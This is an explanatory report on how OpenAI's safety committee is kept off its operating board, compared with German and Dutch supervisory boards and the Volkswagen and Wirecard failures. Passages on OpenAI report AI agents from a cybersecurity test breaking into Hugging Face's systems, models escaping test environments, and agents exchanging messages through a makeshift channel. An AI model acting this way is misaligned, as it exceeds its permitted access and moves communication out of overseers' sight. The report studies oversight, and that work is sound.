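# AI safety overseers kept off company boards: what evidence from two-tier boards and board observers predicts

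## Boards, supervisory boards and board observers

A safety overseer at an artificial intelligence (AI) company checks the company's safety decisions without being one of its managers. Some AI companies keep overseers off the board of directors that runs the business, or let them attend its meetings without a vote. The main case is OpenAI, where a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group, and each has its own board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits on the Foundation's board but only observes the board of OpenAI Group.

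OpenAI adopted this arrangement only in October 2025, but ordinary companies have used similar ones for much longer. German corporations have had a separate board of overseers since the late nineteenth century, Dutch company law builds on the same model, and investors in young companies often negotiate the right to attend board meetings without a vote. Research on all three is the best available guide to whether an overseer kept off the board can learn enough, and do enough, to stop a dangerous decision.

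### What a board does

A board of directors is the small group that directs a company and answers to its owners for its conduct. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), a set of non-binding standards that governments revised in 2023, the board guides strategy, monitors the executives, and chooses and, when necessary, replaces the chief executive. It also reviews risk policy, including how much risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals. One such risk is releasing a product that might do serious harm.

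Executives do the daily work of a company, so they know far more about it than the directors who oversee them. Economists call this gap information asymmetry, and it causes much of the trouble with oversight.

Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation they serve. Care requires them to decide in good faith, with diligence and on a fully informed basis. No director can know everything, so the OECD considers it good practice for directors to check that the company's main information and compliance systems are sound. Loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of private ones.

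Legal duties have two limits as a way to make directors cautious. First, the duty of care governs how a director decides more than what the director decides. The OECD advises countries to protect directors from lawsuits over decisions they made diligently and honestly, even when those decisions turn out badly. Second, directors owe their duty of loyalty to the company on whose board they sit and to all its shareholders, not to a parent organisation that controls it, so a parent can pick its subsidiary's directors but cannot simply give them orders.

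### One board or two

Countries differ on whether executives sit on the same board as the people who oversee them. On a unitary board, the usual form in the United States and Britain, executives and outside directors meet as one body. In a two-tier structure, executives form a management board (the *Vorstand* in Germany), which runs the company, and outsiders form a supervisory board (the *Aufsichtsrat* in Germany, the *raad van commissarissen* in the Netherlands), which oversees the management board. The OECD (2025) compared 52 jurisdictions at the end of 2024 and found 24 with unitary boards, 7 with two-tier boards, 18 that let companies choose, and 3 that offered several options, including hybrids.

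The German state once approved and supervised corporations itself. When it stopped doing so in the late nineteenth century, it required corporations to set up supervisory boards to take over the work. The supervisory board therefore began as a private replacement for a public regulator, so it resembles an AI safety committee more than its later concern with accounts and executive pay would suggest. It now also gives workers a voice. In about 700 German companies, employee and shareholder representatives have nearly equal weight on the board.

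In *The German Supervisory Board*, the legal scholar Klaus Hopt traces the board's authority to its control over managers' careers. It appoints managers, sets their pay and can dismiss them under certain conditions. German law requires the supervisory and management boards to be separate and bars anyone from sitting on both at once.

Dutch law also starts from two tiers but gives companies more choice. Most may decide for themselves whether to have a supervisory board, as Kersten, van der Wegen and Cremers (2026) explain in *Corporate Governance and Directors’ Duties in the Netherlands*. The law requires one only at a "structure company", which is a company that for three years running has had at least €16 million in capital and reserves, at least 100 employees in the Netherlands, and a legally required works council (a body that represents staff). At a structure company the supervisory board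 appoints the managers, a power that shareholders hold at other companies, and the works council can recommend candidates for a third of the supervisory seats. The Dutch supervisory board, like the German one, therefore exists partly for people other than shareholders.

Since 2013 Dutch law has also provided for a unitary board, which structure companies may choose. The outside directors on such a board must still supervise the executives, and the company cannot take that task away from them by dividing up the board's work.

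Hopt considers the clear line between managing and checking the main advantage of two-tier boards, and every member's easy access to information about the company the main advantage of one-tier boards. He finds neither system clearly superior and notes that the two have grown more alike. Still, separating oversight from management makes overseers more independent but less informed. An AI company that keeps its safety overseer off the board makes the same trade-off, and how good it is depends on how much information the overseer loses.

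### The board observer

A board observer has a contractual right to attend board meetings and receive the papers, but not to vote. The scope of that right depends on the contract's wording. Kolter's right is broad. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, he may, as the committee's chair, attend every board and committee meeting of OpenAI Group. He also receives whatever its directors regularly receive, and anything further they receive on safety and security.

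An observer is not a director and so does not ordinarily owe the company a director's duties. An observer who stays silent during a bad decision has usually broken no duty to the company. Kolter's case differs a little because he is a director of the Foundation and owes duties to it.

### Three ways to keep an overseer off the operating board

Calling an overseer "outside the board" can mean quite different things, and the differences affect what the overseer can do.

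An overseer may sit on a higher board, as German supervisory directors do. Its members usually have power over the people below them and sometimes over particular decisions. They are not present when managers debate a plan, and they get most of their information from the managers they are supposed to check.

An overseer may instead attend the operating board (the board that runs the business) without a vote. The observer hears the debate as it happens, including doubts that may never reach a written report. But an observer with no other office can only try to persuade the board or report to someone with more power.

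An overseer may instead choose the directors without sitting on the board, as a controlling shareholder does, or a parent organisation with a subsidiary. This power is large and works well against a board that keeps making bad decisions, but it is poorly suited to stopping a single imminent one, because replacing directors takes time and the overseer may hear of the decision only afterwards. The chosen directors also do not become the overseer's agents, because they owe their loyalty to the company.

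One person can hold several of these positions. Kolter, for example, sits on the Foundation's board, the higher of the two, which gives him a say in who sits on the lower board. He is also an observer on the lower board.

### What an overseer needs in order to stop a decision

An overseer can prevent harm only if it learns of a risky decision in time, can stop or change it, and is willing to do so. An absolute veto does not help a committee that hears about a training run only after it has gone wrong, and a fully informed observer cannot stop a decision if the board is free to ignore their advice.

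Whether overseers learn of problems in time is the hardest thing to judge from documents. A right to receive "all information" covers only documents that exist, and someone must first decide to write a problem up. Overseers are also part-time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The coalition could not tell whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about earlier failures to contain AI models before a serious one became public in July 2026. The committee may have been informed, but outsiders cannot check this, and the rest of its oversight depends on it.

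The power to stop a decision is easier to see, because contracts and statutes spell it out. The strongest tool is an approval right, which means a given kind of decision cannot go ahead without the overseer's consent. The power to appoint and dismiss managers works less directly, because managers have a reason to listen to an overseer who can remove them.

An overseer's willingness to say no depends on whom they feel answerable to, what they stand to lose, and how awkward it is to oppose colleagues. The OECD notes that in two-tier countries the head of the management board sometimes becomes chair of the supervisory board on retirement. Such a chair knows the business thoroughly but may have to judge their own past decisions.

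The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows why these conditions need separate treatment. Wirecard failed in 2020 after a vast accounting fraud, and Germany reformed its rules for managers, supervisory boards and auditors the following year. Wirecard's supervisory board already had the usual power to appoint and dismiss managers, so a remedy that only added formal authority would have missed the problem.

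### How far the comparison with OpenAI holds

Like a supervisory board, the OpenAI Foundation's board hires and fires the people below it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. On paper, that is a stronger right than that of a German supervisory board, which can dismiss managers only under certain conditions. The Foundation's safety committee also has an approval right over the company's safety and security decisions.

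However, the Foundation hires and fires directors, not managers. A German supervisory board deals directly with the executives who run the company, while the Foundation's board has another board between it and OpenAI's executives. With each extra layer, there are more people who could fail to pass on a warning.

In practice the two boards are barely separate, because they have nearly the same members. A campaign group's *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counted eleven Foundation directors in the autumn of 2026, nine of whom also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. The other two were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026. Both are non-voting observers at the company. When the structure took effect, the overlapping directors included Sam Altman, the chief executive. German and Dutch law would both bar a manager from the supervisory board.

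OpenAI says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". The campaigners reply that directors with duties to both a charitable mission and a business seeking investors cannot put the mission first. Both have a point, one about information and the other about independence. Overlapping directors (people who sit on both the overseeing board and the board it oversees) learn what the company's board learns, which solves much of the information problem of a two-tier structure. But the overlap also gives up most of the independence that is the reason for having two tiers. Research on supervisory boards therefore applies only loosely to the nine overlapping directors, who look more like the outside directors of a unitary board. Kolter and Christiano, by contrast, hold something like a supervisory director's position, with an observer's seat added.

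The Foundation's directors have a clearer legal mandate than most overseers. A supervisory director in an ordinary company has to weigh safety against the company's other interests, whereas the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it serves. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, even the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. Ordinary company law has no close equivalent to this rule. It ought to make an overseer more willing to refuse a proposal, but it is hard for outsiders to enforce because it governs what directors may consider.

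The comparison is weakest in the outcomes researchers have measured. Those who study boards have mostly measured profit, executive pay or the dismissal of chief executives, which matter to shareholders and are recorded every year. The harm that a safety overseer exists to prevent is rare, falls largely on outsiders, and may not show up in the accounts until it occurs. Findings about whether board structure affects profit therefore don't show whether it affects the risk of accidents.

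Evidence about how boards work applies to AI safety overseers better than evidence about results. Managers have much the same reasons to soften bad news for an overseer whether the news concerns a loss-making factory or an AI model that got out of its test environment. But studies of boards generally assume that managers know the truth and may hide it, and managers of AI companies may not know it. Not For Private Gain recounts that in May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed AI agents working on separate tasks exchanging messages through a makeshift channel, but did not understand what this meant. An overseer's right to information is much less useful when the managers do not yet understand what they are seeing.

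## How OpenAI separates its safety committee from the company's board

### From advisory panel to independent committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, and the committee had little independence at first. Four directors led it, including chief executive Sam Altman, and the other five members were senior staff such as the chief scientist and the head of security (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June.

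As a result of the review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) that the SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee" with four members, none of them an employee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The others were Nakasone, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee, which, "along with the full board", could delay a major release until it was satisfied with the safety tests. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the rest of the board did not.

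At that point the committee's members sat on the board of the nonprofit, which controlled the business directly. The separation came from the restructuring that followed. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in that state, also examined the plan. Under pressure from both, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter) that the nonprofit would still control. The new corporation got its own board, and the committee stayed with the nonprofit.

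### What the California memorandum grants

OpenAI signed its memorandum with California on October 27, 2025, and Delaware announced parallel commitments the next day. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. But putting those powers in an agreement with a regulator makes them harder to weaken quietly. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to a San Francisco court.

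Paragraph 8 puts the mission-only rule for safety decisions into the company's certificate of incorporation. The rule excludes "any other interest", not just stockholders' financial interests, and covers committee members' decisions too. But it applies only once directors regard a question as one of safety. An engineer might see how soon to resume testing after a fault as a safety decision, while an executive might see it as a scheduling decision, and outsiders cannot see how the board classifies it.

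Under Paragraph 9, the committee stays inside the Foundation and is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The Foundation and the company were to create this right by contract.

The memorandum says the safety right would be "consistent with current practice" but does not describe that practice. This could mean that no model ships until the committee signs off, or only that managers give way when the committee objects. The parties evidently knew how to write a strict veto, because paragraph 7 of the same memorandum lists six actions, such as selling material assets, for which the company needs the Foundation's "prior written approval". The contract should settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it. The company must send the contract and any material amendment to the California Attorney General, who has no express power under the paragraph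 to reject an amendment.

The parties also did not define "safety and security". The memorandum ties the committee's work to processes for "model development and deployment", which leaves much open to dispute. Kolter told O'Brien that the subject ranges from cyberattacks and biological weapons to the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. OpenAI has not said whether it agrees. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee had any say over the company's contract with the Pentagon, which could be classed as a deployment of AI models or as an ordinary sale.

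Paragraph 10 bars the committee's chair from being a director of the company and makes him a board observer instead. It entitles him only to information "shared with the PBC Board", meaning the board of OpenAI Group. This is a serious gap, because the paragraph gives him no right to hear about a problem that managers never report to that board.

The gap matters because many warnings start as judgments by a technical team. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". In July, agents from that testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under paragraph 10, Kolter had no right to the June finding unless someone took it to the company's board. The committee can ask for information in other ways, but it first has to know there is something to ask about.

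Paragraph 11, the clearest grant of power, lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk tests. Managers therefore cannot answer the committee's objection merely by showing that they followed the company's rules.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop training or internal testing. The strongest measure in the paragraph is a halt to release, and some of the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. Paragraph 9 also gives the committee oversight of model development, so it would have a good argument for stopping a dangerous training run, but it would be better to state that power explicitly. The Foundation must notify the Attorney General before materially changing the committee's authority, but it does not need the Attorney General's consent.

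Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, AI models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

On paper, the committee can get help, but someone has to request it, and the Foundation's whole board, not the committee, has the final say. Staff borrowed from the company would also have a conflict of interest, since they would be checking the managers who decide their pay and promotion. A safety committee needs at least a few people who do not expect to return to the company.

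### How a model reaches release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's release procedure and its rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level.

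The procedure starts with automated tests of what a model can do. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper testing. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. After more testing settled the question, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a model that can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

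Staff then write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, what would prevent this, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can recommend release or stronger protections, or ask for more evidence. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

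The advisory group sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. Leadership decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. It also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can act without the group's participation. Nobody involved up to this stage is independent of the chief executive.

Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes", may review decisions, and can require reports from leadership. The board, not the SSC, has the power to reverse a decision, and no written rule requires leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model.

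That is hard to reconcile with an approval right. One reason may be that the framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring and before OpenAI had promised California anything. Actual practice seems stricter than the document. Testifying in May 2026 in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter described asking for more data "prior to final review", which implies that the committee examines models before they are released.

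The public cannot check how this worked for Astra. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out on release day, mentions the committee or the advisory group. The committee may have studied the model closely and approved it, but a company that wants people to trust an independent check should at least report that it took place.

### Changes to the rules since April 2025

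In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, when Astra may have already reached it, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). By then it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

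OpenAI did not rewrite its framework in time. Not For Private Gain found the April 2025 version still in force in early September, when OpenAI declared Astra Critical and prepared to release it. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had specified protections for Astra outside the framework. But the difference matters to an overseer, because a committee with a written standard can ask whether managers met it. Without one, it must decide for itself what would be safe enough, and most of what it knows about the model comes from the people who want to release it.

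On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described its older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, and the new one refers back to it for who decides on releases. The new framework adds little to the role of the safety committee, which receives material updates "for oversight", whereas in 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve its planned safety framework. For European purposes, the overseer is the board of an Irish subsidiary.

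Under the new framework, staff respond to an incident by judging how serious it is, notifying "appropriate internal teams", investigating, and reporting to the authorities where the law requires it. The framework includes no step for telling the committee. OpenAI's internal response plan may contain one, but nothing in the published rules closes the gap in paragraph 10.

More recent changes extend formal checks to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. The company was still working on a framework to put this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers controls on models in research, in use by staff and after release. If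 the committee receives the new documents, it could assess a risky training run before the run continues, which the 2025 procedure does not guarantee.

### Whether the rights would survive a stock market listing

OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The California memorandum has no clause about a public listing, but its general terms suggest that the rights would survive one.

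The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Paragraph 2 preserves that control for as long as the Foundation holds those shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not affect this control. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, except for some issues of another class of shares.

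The committee's approval right is less secure because it rests on the unpublished contract. Outsiders cannot tell whether the contract would end or change on a listing, though the Attorney General should have a copy. The Foundation's directors could also agree to weaken the committee's rights if investors asked them to. They would have to give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a material cut in the Class N rights, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The Attorney General would then have time to object or go to court, but the memorandum contains no express veto. A short clause saying that the committee's powers continue after a listing would remove most of the doubt.

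### Paul Christiano and the present committee

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board and the safety committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where the Foundation says he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

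Christiano is an unusually worried overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and judged that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

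Christiano's observer seat on the company's board is less protected than Kolter's. Paragraph 10 gives observer rights only to the committee's chair, Kolter, so Christiano's rights depend on whatever the Foundation and the company have agreed, and the two could withdraw those rights without breaching that paragraph.

Christiano's appointment also helps to meet a requirement, set by both Delaware and California, that the Foundation have a second director who sits only on its board by late October 2026. He clearly satisfies Delaware's version. California's is less clear because it refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. The Attorney General seems unlikely to insist on that reading, since the evident purpose was to add another independent voice.

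OpenAI's announcement names only Kolter and Christiano as committee members. The committee still had four members in November 2025, including Nakasone, and now has five if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman have all stayed. Any other members must also sit on the company's board, because every Foundation director except Kolter and Christiano does.

### The case for separation and the case against

Supporters of separation can point to the divided loyalty of directors who sit on both boards. Paragraph 8 already binds those directors when they decide on safety, so the legal difference between them and Kolter or Christiano is smaller than it first appears. The practical difference is larger, because a director who has just approved a sales plan that depends on a new model has a reason to see a problem with that model as minor or unrelated to safety. The memorandum addresses this conflict by requiring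 directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties.

This advantage applies to only part of the committee. If the three earlier members remain, people who sit on both boards hold most of its votes. OpenAI has separated the committee's chair from the company's board much more thoroughly than the committee as a whole.

Critics doubt that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has the time and staff to do its job. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public sign of any staff. The Foundation had hired people to give away money but had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company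 is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If its own chair sees it that way, the Foundation may not press hard for the resources that paragraph 13 offers.

The committee may also be reluctant to use its power. Halting a major release would cost the company a great deal, and a part-time overseer would have to insist on it against executives who know the model better. Kolter would not tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He later testified that it had made two formal requests for delay, so its power is not purely nominal. But asking for a delay is easier than refusing a release, and the secrecy means outsiders cannot tell whether the committee rarely needs to intervene or is reluctant to.

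Most of these objections do not really count against separation. A committee of the company's board could be just as short of time and staff. A seat on that board would give Kolter one vote among many, and he can already attend its meetings. He would also gain a director's legal right to inspect the company's records, which is wider than his right as an observer, but the Foundation could give him similar access by contract without reducing his independence.

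The harder problem is that the committee relies on people inside the company for information. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, which they dispute. They appealed to the committee, among others, in an open letter. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whatever the merits of the dismissals, employees' silence is a bigger problem for a committee without its own staff than for most committees.

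Outside assessors may help the committee. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four organisations, including the AI evaluator METR, would begin examining its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Their findings would be most useful to the committee if they reached it without first passing through OpenAI's managers.

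## What German and Dutch supervisory boards have a right to know

Like OpenAI's safety committee, supervisory boards in Germany and the Netherlands depend on managers for most of what they learn. *The German Law of and Experience with the Supervisory Board* (Hopt, 2016) cites a comparative study of European boards that found the same dependence in one-tier and two-tier systems. Managers usually prepare even the decisions the board makes.

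Lawmakers in both countries have tried to reduce this dependence by requiring managers to report and giving overseers the right to investigate. The German rules applied in full to Volkswagen and Wirecard, yet both supervisory boards found out about the misconduct very late.

### What German managers must report

Section 90 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires the management board to report to the supervisory board without being asked. At least once a year it must explain its business plans, including finance, investment and staffing, and account for any departure from earlier targets. If circumstances change, it must report again without delay. It must also report on sales and the state of the business at least every quarter, and on profitability when the supervisory board discusses the annual accounts. Any transaction that could significantly affect profit or the company's ability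 to pay its debts must be reported too, if possible early enough for the supervisory board to comment before the deal goes ahead.

All of these subjects are commercial, so a dangerous product would come up in the regular reports only if it affected plans, sales or money. Another rule partly fills this gap by requiring the management board to tell the supervisory board's chair about "other important events", including events at an affiliated company that could significantly affect the business.

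This rule is looser than the others. Managers need not put the report in writing, and the chair can wait until the next meeting to tell the other members. A listed company's supervisory board has to meet only twice in each half-year, so the other members might not hear a warning for weeks. Any member of either board can demand an earlier meeting, which must then take place within two weeks, but members who have not heard the warning have no reason to ask for one.

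Managers also make the first judgment about what is important. A court may later disagree, but by then the harm has usually happened.

Section 91 adds a duty for the management board to set up monitoring that can detect early any developments that threaten the company's survival. Listed companies also need internal control and risk management systems suited to the size and risks of the business. A serious danger to the public would often threaten the company too, through lawsuits or lost customers. But some dangers fall almost entirely on outsiders, and a manager could leave those out of the monitoring without obviously breaking the rule.

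### What a German supervisory board can ask for

The supervisory board may demand a report on the company's affairs at any time. A single member can make the demand, although the answer goes to the whole board. This right is valuable to a worried director because the managers have to respond even if everyone else on the board would have let the matter drop.

Section 111 of the Act lets the board itself inspect the company's books, records and assets, including cash. It can assign this work to one of its members or hire outside experts. The board also instructs the auditor of the annual accounts. But these powers belong to the board as a whole, so a lone member who doubts a manager's report needs a majority to get an inspection.

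Speaking to employees is harder. The supervisory board can invite experts and people with relevant information to a meeting about a particular matter, but the Act also allows members of the management board to attend. German lawyers have traditionally held that supervisory directors should put their questions to the management board, and should approach employees without its knowledge only in exceptional cases, such as a serious suspicion about the managers themselves. They worry that staff would otherwise answer to two sets of bosses. This approach is reasonable for everyday business, but it makes concealment harder to detect, because employees could often give the board its first grounds for suspicion.

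Supervisory directors have a personal reason to ask questions. They owe the company the same standard of care as managers, and if the company sues them, they must prove that they met it. The usual protection for honest business decisions applies only if they reasonably believed they had adequate information, so a director who never asked questions has a weak defence.

Hopt describes Germany's liability rules as strict but traditionally little enforced. That began to change in 1997, when the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a supervisory board must take action against a manager who has broken his duties. More cases followed after the financial crisis of 2008 exposed serious mistakes and enormous losses.

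### The Dutch rules

The Dutch statute is much shorter. Article 141 has two sentences in Stibbe's *Boek 2 BW aangepast door Voorontwerp Modernisering NV-Recht en evenwichtiger man/vrouw verhouding* (2020), a law firm's working copy of the Civil Code. The management board must give the supervisory board, in good time, the information it needs for its task. At least once a year, the management board must also describe in writing the main lines of its strategy, the general and financial risks, and the company's management and control systems.

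Article 140 defines the supervisory board's task as overseeing the managers' policy and the general course of affairs in the company and its business. This is much broader than the German list of commercial subjects and would easily include a safety problem. But the article sets no timetable apart from the annual report and lists no events that managers must disclose, so managers have to work out for themselves what information the board needs.

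*Management and supervisory boards in the Netherlands in brief* (2025), a guide for directors by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, says that Dutch supervisory directors must ask for more information in writing if they doubt that what they have is complete or accurate. A written request makes it difficult for managers to claim later that nobody raised the problem. According to the guide, such requests are necessary because managers sometimes involve supervisory directors too late, explain a situation only in part, or carry out a decision differently from the way they described it.

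The Corporate Governance Monitoring Committee's *The Dutch Corporate Governance Code* (2025) sets out fuller rules for listed companies. Managers must actively provide information, and each supervisory director is responsible for obtaining what the board needs from the managers, the internal audit department, the external auditor and any body that represents employees, so a director cannot excuse ignorance by saying that the managers kept quiet.

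The code is also clearer than the German statute about getting information without going through management. When the supervisory board considers it necessary, it may obtain information from the company's officers and external advisers and require them to attend its meetings. The company must provide the means. The board does not need to suspect wrongdoing, and the provision does not oblige it to tell the managers first. But the right belongs to the board, not to each member, and "officers" suggests people in positions of some responsibility, so it is debatable whether the provision covers a junior engineer.

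The rules on misconduct require managers to tell the supervisory board's chair, without being asked and without delay, about any signs of actual or suspected material misconduct or irregularities. They cannot wait until they have confirmed a suspicion. An employee with a concern about a member of the management board can go directly to the chair. The external auditor and the internal audit department must also go to the chair when their findings involve a member of the management board. If managers are involved, the supervisory board should be able to run its own investigation.

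Two smaller provisions suit an overseer who is short of time. The supervisory board can temporarily assign one member to supervise more closely and have more regular contact with managers, provided that this member does not start running the company. The company secretary also supports the board by organising its papers and meetings. The secretary often works for both boards, and the management board can appoint or dismiss the secretary only with the supervisory board's approval. A secretary who sees the two boards' interests diverge should report this to the supervisory board's chair. OpenAI's safety committee could benefit from a similar secretary, preferably one whom the company's managers could not dismiss.

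The Dutch code's main weakness is that companies can depart from it if they explain why in their annual report. De Brauw's *Monitoring report on 2024 compliance with Dutch Corporate Governance Code published* (2025) reports that compliance fell in the 2024 financial year. The monitoring committee blamed stricter reporting requirements, and its survey had added Dutch companies listed abroad, which comply less. The fall is therefore weak evidence that managers were keeping more from their supervisory boards.

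### Volkswagen

On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected when a diesel car was being tested for emissions and turned its pollution controls fully on only then. Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Some employees had known about the software for years. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen accepted that supervisors in engine development had turned to it in 2006, when they realised they could not build a diesel engine that would meet American emissions limits and sell well. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that some diesel cars polluted far more on the road than the limits allowed. American regulators spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation, and its staff misled them before admitting on September 3,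 2015 that the software existed.

How much the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, knew is disputed. Staff put a memo about the American results among his weekend papers in May 2014, but Volkswagen later said it had no record of whether he had read it. He also attended a meeting on July 27, 2015, where employees discussed the problem.

Olaf Lies, a regional minister who sat on the supervisory board, told the BBC that directors learned of the software at about the same time as the media. His account seems right, because on September 2, one day before the admission to regulators, the board's executive committee proposed extending Winterkorn's contract to the end of 2018.

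Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the supervisory board until April 2015, later contradicted this, claiming that he had told several senior members about trouble in the United States early that year. They denied it, and the board publicly rejected the claim. Even if Piëch was right, the information stayed within a small group.

The official findings do not mention any request by the board for a report on American emissions before the EPA went public. The board had little reason to ask, since the 2014 study was public but did not name the carmakers. Employee and union representatives held half of the board's seats, but the board did not learn the news through them either. Directors elected by a workforce of hundreds of thousands can know the company well without knowing what one engine department is hiding.

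The board moved quickly after the EPA published its accusation. Winterkorn resigned on September 23, and the board named a successor two days later. It also hired the US law firm Jones Day to investigate, but Volkswagen never published the firm's full findings.

In March 2021, after a further inquiry by a German law firm, the supervisory board concluded that Winterkorn had breached his duty of care. It found that from July 27, 2015, he had failed to clear up the matter promptly or make sure American regulators received truthful answers. The board claimed damages from him, as the 1997 ruling obliges a supervisory board to do when it has a good case. Winterkorn has denied wrongdoing.

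Volkswagen's defence against shareholders who sued over late disclosure is especially relevant to safety overseers. The company argued that its top managers saw the diesel problem as one product issue among many and expected to settle it with regulators for an affordable fine. If so, the supervisory board received no report because engineers concealed the cause and managers underestimated the consequences. The duty to report important events could therefore fail without anyone at the top deciding to hide anything.

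### Wirecard

Wirecard's supervisory board had far more warning. The company claimed that partner firms processed payments for it in countries where it had no licence, and that its share of the income went into trust accounts in Asia. The *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and in January 2019 it reported suspected forgery at the company's Singapore office. In October 2019 it published internal documents that suggested much of the partner business was fictitious.

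The managers' reports to the board described a fast-growing company. The annual accounts seemed to confirm this, and the auditor, EY, had approved them for years. In 2022 a Munich court declared the accounts for 2017 and 2018 void. The board had therefore received the regular financial reports it was legally entitled to, but they were false.

The board was slow to use its stronger powers. It did not set up an audit committee until 2019. In October of that year, about nine months after the Singapore report, it hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit, the sort of independent inspection that section 111 allows.

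KPMG reported on April 28, 2020, that it could not establish whether the partner income for 2016 to 2018 existed. Wirecard had supplied some documents months late and others not at all, and the partner firms would not cooperate. German law let the supervisory board have experts inspect the company's own books, but the board could not compel outsiders to show theirs, and banks and partners abroad held the evidence that mattered.

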